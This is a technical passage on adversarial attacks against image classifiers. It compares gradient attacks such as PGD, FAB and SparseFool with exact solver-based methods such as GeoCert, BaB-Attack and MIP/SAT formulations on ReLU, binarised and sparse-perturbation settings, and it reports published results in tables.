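Like DeepFool, FAB approximates the decision boundary near its current point with a flat surface. It finds the point on that surface nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever it crosses the real boundary, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. It therefore follows the boundary while getting closer to the original image.

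Croce and Hein attribute the failure of the other attacks to gradient masking, meaning that training has made the gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples that still exist. They argue that FAB is less affected because it uses the gradient's direction but not its length. This can't be the whole explanation, since the L2 version of PGD in their experiments also rescaled every gradient to the same length.

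PGD can be stronger than FAB. When Croce and Hein tested the same network at an L-infinity budget of 0.35, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 13.8%, while FAB reduced it to 23.8%. FAB is far faster than the linear-region attack. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, FAB with 100 restarts took about 12 seconds per image and the linear-region attack took about 18 minutes, though the hardware may have differed.

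### An exact search over regions

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) describes GeoCert, a search over regions that can show that the best example found is the nearest one, which random sampling of regions can never do. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the image and computes the distance from the image to each of the region's walls. It then examines the nearest wall it hasn't yet examined. If that wall leads to a neighbouring region, GeoCert adds the new region's walls to the list of walls to examine and repeats the step. If the wall is part of the decision boundary, the search ends, because everything closer to the image has already been ruled out.

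The network with one ReLU described earlier has two regions, which meet at a wall at x = −0.5. The image at 0 is 0.5 from this wall and 2.5 from the decision boundary on the right, so GeoCert crosses the wall first. It then finds the other decision boundary at −0.833. This boundary is now the nearest item on the list, so the minimum distortion is 0.833.

Croce and Hein found it impractical to search neighbouring regions because many regions can meet at a corner. GeoCert avoids this problem by moving only between regions that share a whole wall. Jordan and colleagues prove that, except in rare degenerate cases, two such regions differ in the state of exactly one ReLU. The distance from the image to the current wall is also a proven lower bound on the minimum distortion, so a search that runs out of time still returns a certificate for a smaller perturbation budget.

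GeoCert can require a lot of computation, because a region can have as many walls as the network has ReLUs, and finding the distance to each wall may require its own linear or quadratic program. A gradient attack can reduce this work by finding an adversarial example first, since GeoCert can then ignore every wall farther away than that example. ReLUs that are stable within that distance can't form any of the remaining walls.

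### How BaB-Attack combines the two kinds of search

BaB-Attack searches for an adversarial example within a fixed L-infinity distance of an image. Like a MIP solver, it splits ReLUs into their on and off cases and bounds the margin in each piece. Zhang and colleagues thought general-purpose solvers were slow at this because they don't exploit the structure of the neural network, make little use of GPUs, and can't use inputs from gradient attacks that almost fool the classifier. On the images they studied, gradient attacks had found only such inputs.

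The bounds come from α,β-CROWN, a verifier that passes bounds through the network layer by layer on a graphics card. It computes them without solving a linear program and can handle thousands of pieces at once. BaB-Attack discards every piece with a positive bound.

Verifiers usually split the piece with the worst bound, which produces a wide and shallow search tree because every piece eventually needs a proof. An attack needs only one adversarial example, so BaB-Attack goes deep quickly. It uses beam search, which keeps a limited number of pieces at each stage. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, it splits eight ReLUs at a time, so each piece becomes 2⁸ = 256 smaller ones. It then draws the pieces to keep at random, giving a piece with a negative lower bound B the weight

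exp(−0.1 × B)

A piece with a bound of −20 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first as one with a bound of −10. A very negative bound doesn't prove that the piece contains an adversarial example, but it leaves more room for one. After several rounds, BaB-Attack passes the most promising pieces to a MIP solver, which has a much smaller problem to solve because many ReLUs are already fixed.

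Meanwhile, BaB-Attack collects a pool of near misses, which are images within the budget that the network still classifies correctly but with a small margin. The first come from a version of PGD that chooses varied starting points, and later ones come from the verifier and the small MIPs. BaB-Attack keeps those with the lowest margins and distinct ReLU patterns, and uses them in two ways.

BaB-Attack uses diving, which means fixing many ReLUs at once without exploring the alternatives. If a ReLU is in the same state, on or off, in every near miss in the pool, BaB-Attack fixes it in that state. This shrinks the small MIPs further but may exclude the only adversarial example.

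BaB-Attack also uses large neighbourhood search. It takes one near miss and fixes each ReLU on or off as it is for that image, except for the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree. A small MIP then finds the best image and the best setting for those remaining ReLUs. In the one-ReLU network, PGD can get stuck at x = 1, where the margin is 0.3 and the ReLU is off. Once the search frees that ReLU, the solver can move to x = −1, where the margin is −0.3, without passing through the higher margins in between.

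Zhang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from the near misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them. The neighbourhood search runs on CPUs while the beam search runs on the GPU.

### Results on the hard images

For each of eight networks, Zhang and colleagues took all 10,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 test images and attacked the correctly classified ones with AutoAttack and two versions of PGD. Both PGD versions used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. One targeted several wrong classes, and the other used the varied starting points. If every attack failed on an image, they tried to certify it with α,β-CROWN, and they call the image hard if that failed too.

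The table covers six of the eight networks, because the other two had almost no hard images. The ReLU counts are approximate and calculated from the layer sizes. "Best other attack" is the highest number of successes by any of six further attacks, including FAB and Square Attack run with more computation than they normally get in AutoAttack. BaB-Attack and the MIP solver each had a time limit of one hour per image, and the mean times exclude time-outs.

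| Network | ReLUs | Budget | Hard images | Best other attack | MIP solver | BaB-Attack | MIP mean time | BaB-Attack mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,300 | 0.3 | 47 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 66 s | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 4,800 | 0.3 | 616 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 s | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 6,200 | 2/255 | 151 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 989 s | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 6,200 | 2/255 | 265 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 867 s | 96 s |
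| CIFAR-10 E | 6,200 | 2/255 | 914 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 s | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2,600 | 2/255 | 1,207 | 1 | 9 | 26 | 938 s | 66 s |

On A, C and D, BaB-Attack was faster than the MIP solver but succeeded equally often. On B, E and F, it also found more adversarial examples. The MIP solver was a strong baseline because Zhang and colleagues gave it tighter bounds on the ReLUs than Tjeng and colleagues had used. The mean times may cover different images for the two methods, so their ratio is only a rough guide to the speedup on any one image.

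The comparison with the six other attacks is less even, because none of them averaged more than 12 seconds per image, while BaB-Attack could run for an hour with eight processor cores and a graphics card. The other attacks might have succeeded on a few more images with longer runs. But PGD had already used 500 restarts on each image, so more restarts alone would probably not have closed the gap.

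Zhang and colleagues switched off parts of BaB-Attack to see which ones mattered. On network B, a beam search that chose pieces at random succeeded on 4 images, and one guided by the verifier's bounds succeeded on 6. Adding diving to the guided search raised this to 10, adding neighbourhood search instead raised it to 31, and adding both raised it to 32. Most of the successes on B therefore depended on neighbourhood search, which starts from near misses. On network A, the bounds made more difference, raising the number of successes from 8 to 16. Neighbourhood search added the last 4, and diving added none.

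These results are consistent with a 2017 finding by Carlini and colleagues that gradient descent found the nearest adversarial example much more often after a small step towards it. The gradient attacks on network B had often come close to an adversarial example, and a solver could finish the search by changing the states of a limited set of ReLUs.

### Why these successes say little about PGD's average

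Zhang and colleagues selected the hard images because PGD had failed on them, so PGD's success rate there is zero by construction, and any attack that succeeds even once will look better. If they had selected images on which the MIP solver had timed out, the solver's success rate would have been zero and PGD might have looked better.

An estimate of how often the standard attacks succeed on vulnerable images must include the images that the selection removed. The table gives this estimate for all eight networks. The lower end of each range in the last column assumes that every unresolved image is vulnerable, while the upper end counts as vulnerable only the images that an attack broke.

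| Network | Broken by standard attacks | Added by BaB-Attack | Unresolved | Standard attacks' share of vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 20 | 27 | 97.1–98.7% |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 32 | 584 | 78.7–98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 3 | 148 | 91.7–99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 1 | 264 | 86.1–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 6 | 908 | 69.4–99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 26 | 1,181 | 77.7–99.4% |
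| CIFAR-10 G | 1,071 | not run | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 H | 463 | not run | 1 | 99.8–100% |

On network A, the standard attacks found at least 97% of the vulnerable images, even though BaB-Attack broke 20 of the 47 images on which they failed. On network E, the standard attacks could have found anywhere from 69.4% to 99.7% of the vulnerable images, and BaB-Attack's six successes barely narrow that range. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from images on which no attack succeeded and no verifier proved robustness. Many of these hard images may have no adversarial example, so 88 successes in 3,200 attempts is not a fair measure of BaB-Attack.

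Tjeng and colleagues attacked networks G and H with PGD at settings they did not report. Their PGD broke 909 images on G, which has 6,244 ReLUs, and 359 on H, which has 107,496. The stronger set of standard attacks broke 1,071 and 463. On G, α,β-CROWN certified all the other correctly classified images, so these attacks had found every vulnerable one. On H, they missed at most one. The misses that Tjeng and colleagues reported on these two networks therefore came from a weak attack, and finding them did not require a solver. Both networks had certified training, which makes them easy to verify, so the result may not carry over to networks like E.

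### Why BaB-Attack is not exact

If BaB-Attack finds no adversarial example, one may still exist, because its beam search drops parts of the search space that it has not ruled out and, as run, never returns to them. Diving and neighbourhood search also fix some ReLUs as active or inactive without proof that the choice is right.

A version of BaB-Attack that went back to every dropped piece would eventually either find an adversarial example or prove that there is none, which would make it an exact attack for the fixed-budget problem. Zhang and colleagues note this but say that the search would often need an infeasible amount of time and memory. They recommend running faster attacks first and using BaB-Attack only on the images where those fail. They built it into α,β-CROWN for networks small enough to verify, and did not intend it for large vision models.

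Search methods designed for verification can also miss adversarial examples that are known to exist. The networks in *SoundnessBench* contain 206 planted examples that PGD and AutoAttack missed. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, had 100 seconds to find each one. No verifier found more than a quarter of the planted examples on any type of ReLU network in the benchmark, although the inputs were small (at most 75 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit).

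## Binarised networks, whose gradients are uninformative

A binarised network restricts its weights and activations to +1 and −1 to save memory and run on cheap, low-power chips. Its scores change only in jumps, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack can therefore fail even if nearly every image has an adversarial example within the budget. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attacked a binarised CIFAR-10 classifier that classified 89.69% of test images correctly. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD left 78.01% correct, while a version of PGD adapted to such networks left 0.01%.

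### Zero slopes and substitute slopes

A unit in a binarised network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of the sum. If the sum is 0.3, changing it to 0.29 or 0.31 doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero. The output jumps when the sum is exactly zero, so no derivative exists there. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so a single layer of these units makes the whole gradient zero, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged.

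Training by gradient descent has the same problem. The usual remedy is to compute the scores with the sign function but compute the gradient as if that function had a slope of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and a slope of 0 elsewhere. An attacker can use this substitute gradient too.

The substitute gradient shows which changes push a unit's sum towards zero, but not whether the sum will cross zero within the budget. The slope is the same for a sum of 0.9 as for a sum of 0.01, which is much easier to flip, and it is zero for a sum of 1.1. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) varied one input of a network with three layers of 30 units and plotted its scores. When they replaced the sign functions with the substitute, the scores followed very different curves, so the substitute's slope was a poor guide to the real network.

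### The whole network as a MIP

Khalil and colleagues avoided gradients by writing the network as a mixed-integer program. Each unit gets a 0-1 variable h, which is 1 if the unit outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. If the unit's sum a lies between L and U for every image within the budget, with L negative and U positive, two inequalities tie h to a:

a ≤ U · h

a ≥ L · (1 − h)

With h = 0 the sum can't be positive, and with h = 1 it can't be negative. The next layer's sums are linear in the h's, so the rest of the network needs no further 0-1 variables. The solver maximises the score of a target class minus the score of the predicted class, and the attack succeeds if the result is positive. The target was always the class with the second-highest score.

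The linear relaxation of this program is weak. If L = −10, U = 10 and the sum is −1, the true h is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.9, nearly the full range. For a ReLU with the same bounds and input, the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 4.5 out of a possible 10. Khalil and colleagues believe the weak relaxation is largely why the solver was slow.

They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The networks had two layers of 100 to 500 units or three to five layers of 100. On two layers of 100 units, at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, the solver found the best attack for every test image, in 27 seconds on average. On two layers of 200 units, the average at the same budget was 777 seconds. At larger budgets most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds. The full MIP therefore stopped being practical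 at around 400 hidden units, even for a change of 1% in pixel intensity. (Khalil and colleagues also give a limit of three minutes for all methods, which can't have applied to runs that averaged 777 seconds.)

### IProp: one layer at a time

To attack the larger networks, Khalil and colleagues developed IProp, which replaces the full program with a sequence of small MIPs. It starts at the last hidden layer, where it is easy to work out which output of each unit would help the attack. No allowed image is likely to produce all these outputs at once, so IProp keeps the units whose outputs are already right and tries to switch a few more, at first 5% of the layer's width.

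IProp then solves a small MIP to find outputs of the layer below that would meet as many of these goals as possible. If several solutions are equally good, it takes the one closest to the layer's current outputs, since that is probably easier to reach. Those outputs become the goals for the next layer down. Once IProp has goals for the first hidden layer, it solves a final MIP to find a perturbation within the budget that meets them. It runs the perturbed image through the real network and keeps the perturbation if it improves the attack. After five rounds without improvement, it halves the number of units it tries to switch.

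Each small MIP covers only one layer, and a solver usually finished it within seconds. But IProp isn't an exact attack, because it may choose a goal for an upper layer that no image within the budget can reach, when a different goal might have worked. As Kim and Luedtke (2025) note in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, IProp can find adversarial examples but can't certify that there are none.

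Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with an iterated version of FGSM on 100 test images from each dataset. They plotted the success rates without giving the numbers. At small budgets on small networks, IProp succeeded almost as often as the full MIP. It beat FGSM on nearly every network at every budget they tried, including 0.005. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp usually overtook it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of five seconds of FGSM could raise IProp's success rate considerably.

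### How strong was the FGSM baseline?

The full MIP shows that FGSM missed attacks on the small networks, but not that every gradient attack would have missed them. Khalil and colleagues do not mention random restarts, and they describe taking the gradient of the network with substitute units in place of the sign functions. If they used the substitutes to compute the scores as well as the slopes, this probably weakened the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that, on other networks, using the substitute for both was either completely ineffective or many times less effective than using it for the slopes alone.

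Gupta and Ajanthan later compared their adapted attack, PGD++, with IProp on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units. PGD++ changed the network's prediction more often at every perturbation budget they plotted. The comparison covers only one network, and it may favour PGD++, which can end at any wrong class while IProp targets a particular one. Still, IProp's earlier lead over FGSM seems to have come largely from FGSM being a weak baseline, which removes much of the reason to think that binarised networks need a combinatorial attack.

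### Repairing PGD

Croce and Hein pointed out that the cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient when the differences between class scores are large. In binarised networks, sums of many +1s and −1s can make these differences large. With two classes and a difference of 40, the probability of the true class is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. PGD++ multiplies all the scores by a constant β before computing the loss. With β = 0.1, the difference becomes 4 and the probability falls to about 0.982, which gives the attack a usable gradient.

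The right β depends on the network. One version of PGD++ sets it so that, on average, a signal passes from the pixels to the scores without growing or shrinking, then checks that the true class's probability isn't too close to 1. Another version searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the image. A fixed β of 0.1 weakened PGD on one adversarially trained network with binary weights, where the attack left 54.22% of images correctly classified, compared with 41.34% without β.

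The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after PGD and after the first version of PGD++, at a budget of 8/255. Both attacks used 20 steps and one random start.

| Architecture | Binary weights, PGD | Binary weights, PGD++ | Binary weights and activations, PGD | Binary weights and activations, PGD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.98% | 0.00% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | 47.32% | 0.00% | 78.01% | 0.01% |
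| ResNet-50 | 43.14% | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.11% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 0.10% |

On three of the four architectures, PGD did worse against networks in which only the weights were binary than against fully binarised ones. The activations in the weight-only networks have ordinary derivatives, so the sign function was not the main obstacle. Restarting PGD 20 times still left the fully binarised VGG-16 with 59.26% accuracy. Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, reduced that network's accuracy to 0.38% using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

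These networks are far too large for an exact attack, but one would add little, because an attack that succeeds on every image has already found the exact adversarial error. This doesn't apply to networks that resist PGD++, such as the adversarially trained network above. The two versions of PGD++ left it with 40.76% and 40.67% accuracy, and its true adversarial accuracy could be much lower.

### Spoiled gradients as a defence

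Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when a defence's design causes gradient masking, which does not remove the adversarial examples. A defence can mask gradients by including a step with no derivative, by adding randomness, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

An attacker who knows the defence can adapt to each kind of obfuscated gradient. If a step has no derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the real step on the forward pass and use the gradient of a smooth approximation on the backward pass, as the substitute gradient does for binarised networks. If the defence is random, they average the gradient over many random draws. If the gradient vanishes or explodes, they rewrite the problem using other variables. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Adapted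 attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% on six of the seven and to 55% on the other.

They also consider gradients suspect if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or if an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access. An attack should also succeed more often as its budget grows, and on every image if the budget is unlimited.

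Binarised networks show some of these signs, although they weren't designed as a defence. Galloway et al. (2018), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, an early study of their robustness, warned that some of them mask their gradients. When Gupta and Ajanthan checked a binarised ResNet-18, running PGD for more steps didn't improve it, and adversarial examples made on an ordinary network worked better than those made on the binarised one. PGD did improve with a larger perturbation budget, so that check alone would not have revealed the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that passing all the checks doesn't prove the gradients are sound.

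### What an exact solver still finds

An exact solver doesn't use gradients, so uninformative gradients can't change its answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, used a satisfiability (SAT) solver to compute exact adversarial accuracy on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Each binarised unit becomes a condition of the form "at least b of these inputs are true", and they modified the solver to handle such conditions directly.

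Their small network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and the large one has four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 units. They trained both against PGD, which used a smoother substitute gradient that they tuned to make the attack as strong as possible. The test attack ran for 100 steps. The solver finished on every image.

| Data | Network | Budget | Accuracy without attack | After PGD | Exact | PGD's share of vulnerable images |
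|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 0.1 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 49% |
| MNIST | Large | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 34% |
| MNIST | Small | 0.3 | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 49% |
| MNIST | Large | 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 2/255 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 8/255 | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 70% |
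| CIFAR-10 | Large | 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 69% |

PGD missed between 30% and 66% of the vulnerable images, even with a substitute gradient chosen to suit the network. Binarisation may not be the only cause. Jia and Rinard quote earlier results for ReLU networks with the small architecture, on which PGD missed about 18% of the vulnerable MNIST images at a budget of 0.1 but about two thirds at 0.3, which is worse than on the binarised network.

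These misses can reverse a comparison between two networks. At a budget of 0.1, PGD left 93.47% accuracy on the small MNIST network trained for that budget and 91.74% on the one trained for 0.3, so the network trained for 0.1 looks more robust. The exact figures are 89.29% and 90.24%, so the network trained for 0.3 is more robust at this budget. The ranking also reverses for the large networks.

The choice of substitute gradient also matters. On one small network, switching from the standard substitute to a smoother one raised PGD's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%. When Jia and Rinard trained the large CIFAR-10 network with different substitutes, PGD missed most of the resulting difference in robustness. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 22.79% and 24.98%, while exact accuracy ranged from 11.13% with the standard substitute to 20.08% with the tuned one.

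Jia and Rinard didn't scale the scores as PGD++ does, and they mention no restarts, so a stronger gradient attack might have found many of the examples that PGD missed. The networks are also unusual. They round each MNIST pixel to a multiple of 0.61, so a black pixel is still black after a change of 0.3. The rounding adds another flat step for PGD to cross and probably makes the problem easier for the solver. Training also encouraged sparse weights and low counts b, and the solver then took less than 0.01 seconds per image on average. On a large MNIST network trained without the penalty on b, the solver timed out after an hour on 65% of 40 sampled images.

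### Results from 2025 and 2026

Exact methods have also improved for binarised networks not trained to be easy to verify. Kim and Luedtke work forwards from the pixels, one layer at a time, and look for units that can't switch within the budget and for pairs of outputs that can't occur together. Adding these facts to the MIP raised the number of MNIST problems solved within an hour from 376 to 431, out of 445. Most of the tests used L1 budgets. On their largest network, with layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 units, the average L1 distance they could certify rose from 2.17 to 3.88, and the higher figure is equivalent to turning about four pixels from black to white. For L-infinity, they certified an average of only 0.032 on a network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 units.

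A solver can also have bugs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that produces, with each answer, a proof that a separate program can check.

Networks with a few more bits per number raise the same doubts about gradient attacks. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier without access to its weights. They recorded its outputs for 50,000 images, trained an ordinary network to imitate them, and ran FGSM and PGD on the imitation. The resulting examples lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 47.30 percentage points, from 85.30% to 38.00%. The best attack that worked directly from the network's confidence scores lowered it by only 19.70 points. On full-precision networks, the imitation method did worse than existing attacks, which suggests that the 8-bit network had looked robust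 because the usual attacks were poorly suited to it.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks keep more accuracy than full-precision ones under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at small perturbation budgets, but lose it faster as the budget grows. Without exact results or an attack adapted to these networks, the advantage at small budgets could come from real robustness or just from uninformative gradients.

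## Sparse attacks: how few pixels must change

The number of changed pixels goes up in whole steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, like that of a binarised network's scores. A gradient attack therefore can't use this derivative to reduce the count. A solver has to deal with the number of possible pixel sets, which is 2.4 trillion for sets of five pixels in an MNIST image. The two kinds of attack can still agree on small networks with small budgets. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, ran a gradient attack on eleven small classifiers and then tried to certify the images it had not broken. At a budget of three pixels they certified all 940 of these images, so the attack had found every vulnerable one.

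### Counting pixels in a mixed-integer program

To count pixels, a mixed-integer program gives each pixel i a 0-1 variable sᵢ that permits a change. If the pixel's original value is xᵢ, its change δᵢ must satisfy

−xᵢ · sᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ (1 − xᵢ) · sᵢ

Pixel i keeps its value if sᵢ = 0 and can take any value from 0 to 1 if sᵢ = 1. The solver either minimises the sum of the sᵢ subject to misclassification, or keeps the sum within a fixed limit and minimises the margin. In a colour image, the three channels of a pixel share one sᵢ, so changing all three counts the same as changing one.

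These variables add to the ones for unstable ReLUs, and a pixel budget tends to leave more ReLUs unstable. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 keeps every pixel within 0.1 of its original value, whereas a budget of five pixels lets any five pixels take any value in their range. A solver that computes bounds without using the five-pixel limit must allow every pixel to vary over its whole range at once.

Minimising the L1 distance avoids the extra 0-1 variables and still tends to change few pixels. For a linear classifier, the problem is a linear program, which has an optimal solution at a corner of the allowed region. At such a corner, every pixel except at most one is either unchanged or at an end of its range. In a ReLU network, each ReLU whose input is zero at the solution can add one more partly changed pixel.

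An attack that minimises L1 distance may change more pixels than necessary, because L1 distance measures the total change rather than the number of pixels changed. But no greyscale pixel can change by more than 1, so the minimum L1 distance, rounded up, is a lower bound on the number of pixels an attack must change. For example, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to attack their adversarially trained network and reached a mean L1 distance of 6.36, so those attacks must change more than six pixels on average.

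### Four pixels, four objectives

In a small example, a linear classifier takes a four-pixel image as input and has a margin of 1. Changing a pixel lowers the margin by the size of the change times the pixel's weight. The weights are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each pixel can change by at most 1, and the attack must lower the margin to zero.

The attack needs to change two pixels, because the largest weight, 0.6, is less than the margin of 1, and the two largest add up to 1.1. To minimise L1, it changes the pixel with the largest weight first. Changing that pixel by the maximum of 1 lowers the margin by 0.6, and changing the second, whose weight is 0.5, by 0.8 removes the remaining 0.4. The L2 optimum changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The L-infinity optimum changes every pixel by the same amount, 1 divided by the sum of the weights.

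| Objective | Changes to the four pixels | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (one solution) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| L1 | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.281 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.698, 0.581, 0.465, 0.349 | 4 | 2.093 | 1.078 | 0.698 |
| L-infinity | 0.556, 0.556, 0.556, 0.556 | 4 | 2.222 | 1.111 | 0.556 |

Each row is a true optimum for its own objective, on the same image and classifier, yet the L-infinity attack changes twice as many pixels as the L1 attack. Comparing the sparse output of an L1 solver with the dense output of L-infinity PGD therefore compares their objectives rather than their search methods.

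The L0 and L1 optima can also differ. If the second pixel is mid-grey, it can change by only 0.5. Changing the first and third pixels fully still brings the margin to zero, because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The L1 optimum instead changes all three pixels, by 1, 0.5 and 0.375, for a total of 1.875, compared with 2 for the two-pixel solution.

### Integer programs with sparse answers

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used a solver to find adversarial examples of minimum L1 distance for MNIST digits. They required the network to misclassify each digit as the one five higher, modulo 10, so a 0 became a 5 and a 6 became a 1. The wrong digit's score also had to be at least 20% above every other score, so these examples are farther from the original than misclassification alone requires. Even so, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough.

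Fischetti and Jo then repeated the attack with a limit of 0.2 on the change to any pixel, and the solver had to change more pixels. They contrast their sparse perturbations with the noise-like ones that standard methods produce, but this second experiment shows that much of the contrast comes from the constraints. They did not run a gradient attack for comparison.

The networks were tiny, with 93% to 96% accuracy. Each row below averages 100 runs, and runs that hit the 300-second limit count as 300 seconds. "Tightened" means that Fischetti and Jo first computed better bounds for each ReLU, once per network. The reported times exclude this step.

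| Hidden units | Solved, default bounds | Mean time | Solved, tightened bounds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8+8+8 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8+8+8+8+8+8 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20+10+8+8 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20+10+8+8+8 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20+20+10+10+10 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

The solver could take an hour or more on a network with 186 hidden units. Fischetti and Jo suggested finding a first solution by gradient descent and then improving it with the solver. They also noted that their program could limit the number of changed pixels.

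*Mathematical Programming Approach for Adversarial Attack Modelling* (Ibn-Khedher, Ibn Khedher and Hadji, 2021) gives each input its own 0-1 variable and puts the number of changed inputs in the objective instead of strictly limiting it. The objective also rewards larger changes, so the solver does not simply minimise the count. Its success condition is also weak, because it caps the network's outputs at a chosen value without requiring a wrong class to overtake the right one.

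Ibn-Khedher and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 10 or 20 units per layer. The solver changed less than 40% of the inputs when the objective used a linear distance and 60% when it used a Euclidean one, taking under a minute on average. The difference agrees with the four-pixel example, but they report no results for an image dataset or a gradient attack.

### Gradient attacks that look for few pixels

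Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. At first, every pixel is free to change. After each successful run, the attack uses the gradient to pick the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification, restores its original value and freezes it. The process stops when the L2 attack fails on the pixels that are still free. A frozen pixel never becomes free again, so one bad early choice can make the attack change more pixels than necessary.

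*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises the L1 norm of the change as a substitute for the number of changed pixels. It runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and approximates the boundary with a flat surface through that point. It then changes the pixel with the largest weight until the image reaches the surface. If the pixel reaches the end of its range first, the attack moves on to the pixel with the next largest weight, and so on. If the network still classifies the resulting image correctly, the attack repeats the process from that image.

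The limits on pixel values matter far more for sparse attacks than for dense ones, because sparse attacks change individual pixels by large amounts. Modas and colleagues first tried a version of DeepFool that minimised L1 without these limits. On an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the results to valid values, the success rate fell to 13%.

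SparseFool respects the limits, but it ranks pixels by weight rather than by how much each can contribute within its range. In the four-pixel example with the mid-grey pixel, this rule changes three pixels when two would be enough. On real networks the excess can be much larger. On a VGG-19 classifier for CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels. The "one-pixel attack", an evolutionary search that uses no gradients and adds pixels until it succeeds, needed only 0.15%, which is one or two pixels. The one-pixel attack took 103 seconds per image, against 0.34 seconds for SparseFool, and Modas and colleagues could run it on only 100 images.

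On MNIST the order reversed, with SparseFool changing a median of 1.66% of the pixels (about 13) and the evolutionary search changing 9.43%. Neither method reliably estimates the minimum number of pixels that must change, and a comparison on a single dataset could have favoured either.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, work with the count more directly. They replace it with a smooth approximation,

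Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.909 and a change of 0.01 as 0.091. This function has a slope, so gradient descent can shrink small changes, but it seldom makes them exactly zero. After each step, the attack therefore resets every change below a threshold to zero.

σ-zero's threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the current image is misclassified, which removes more pixels from the perturbation. It falls while the image is correctly classified, so σ-zero can restore pixels it removed earlier, which Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack cannot do. σ-zero also needs no search over the constant c that balances misclassification against distance, because its loss includes a penalty of 1 that disappears once the image is misclassified, while the approximate count of changed inputs, divided by the total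 number of inputs, always stays below 1.

The table gives the median number of input values changed by σ-zero and three earlier attacks. EAD is mainly an L1 attack, FMN is a fast minimum-norm attack that works with several norms, and Brendel-Bethge here starts from a given misclassified image. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were trained to resist attacks, and the ImageNet network is an ordinary ResNet-18.

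| Attack | MNIST, first network | MNIST, second network | CIFAR-10, first network | CIFAR-10, second network | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
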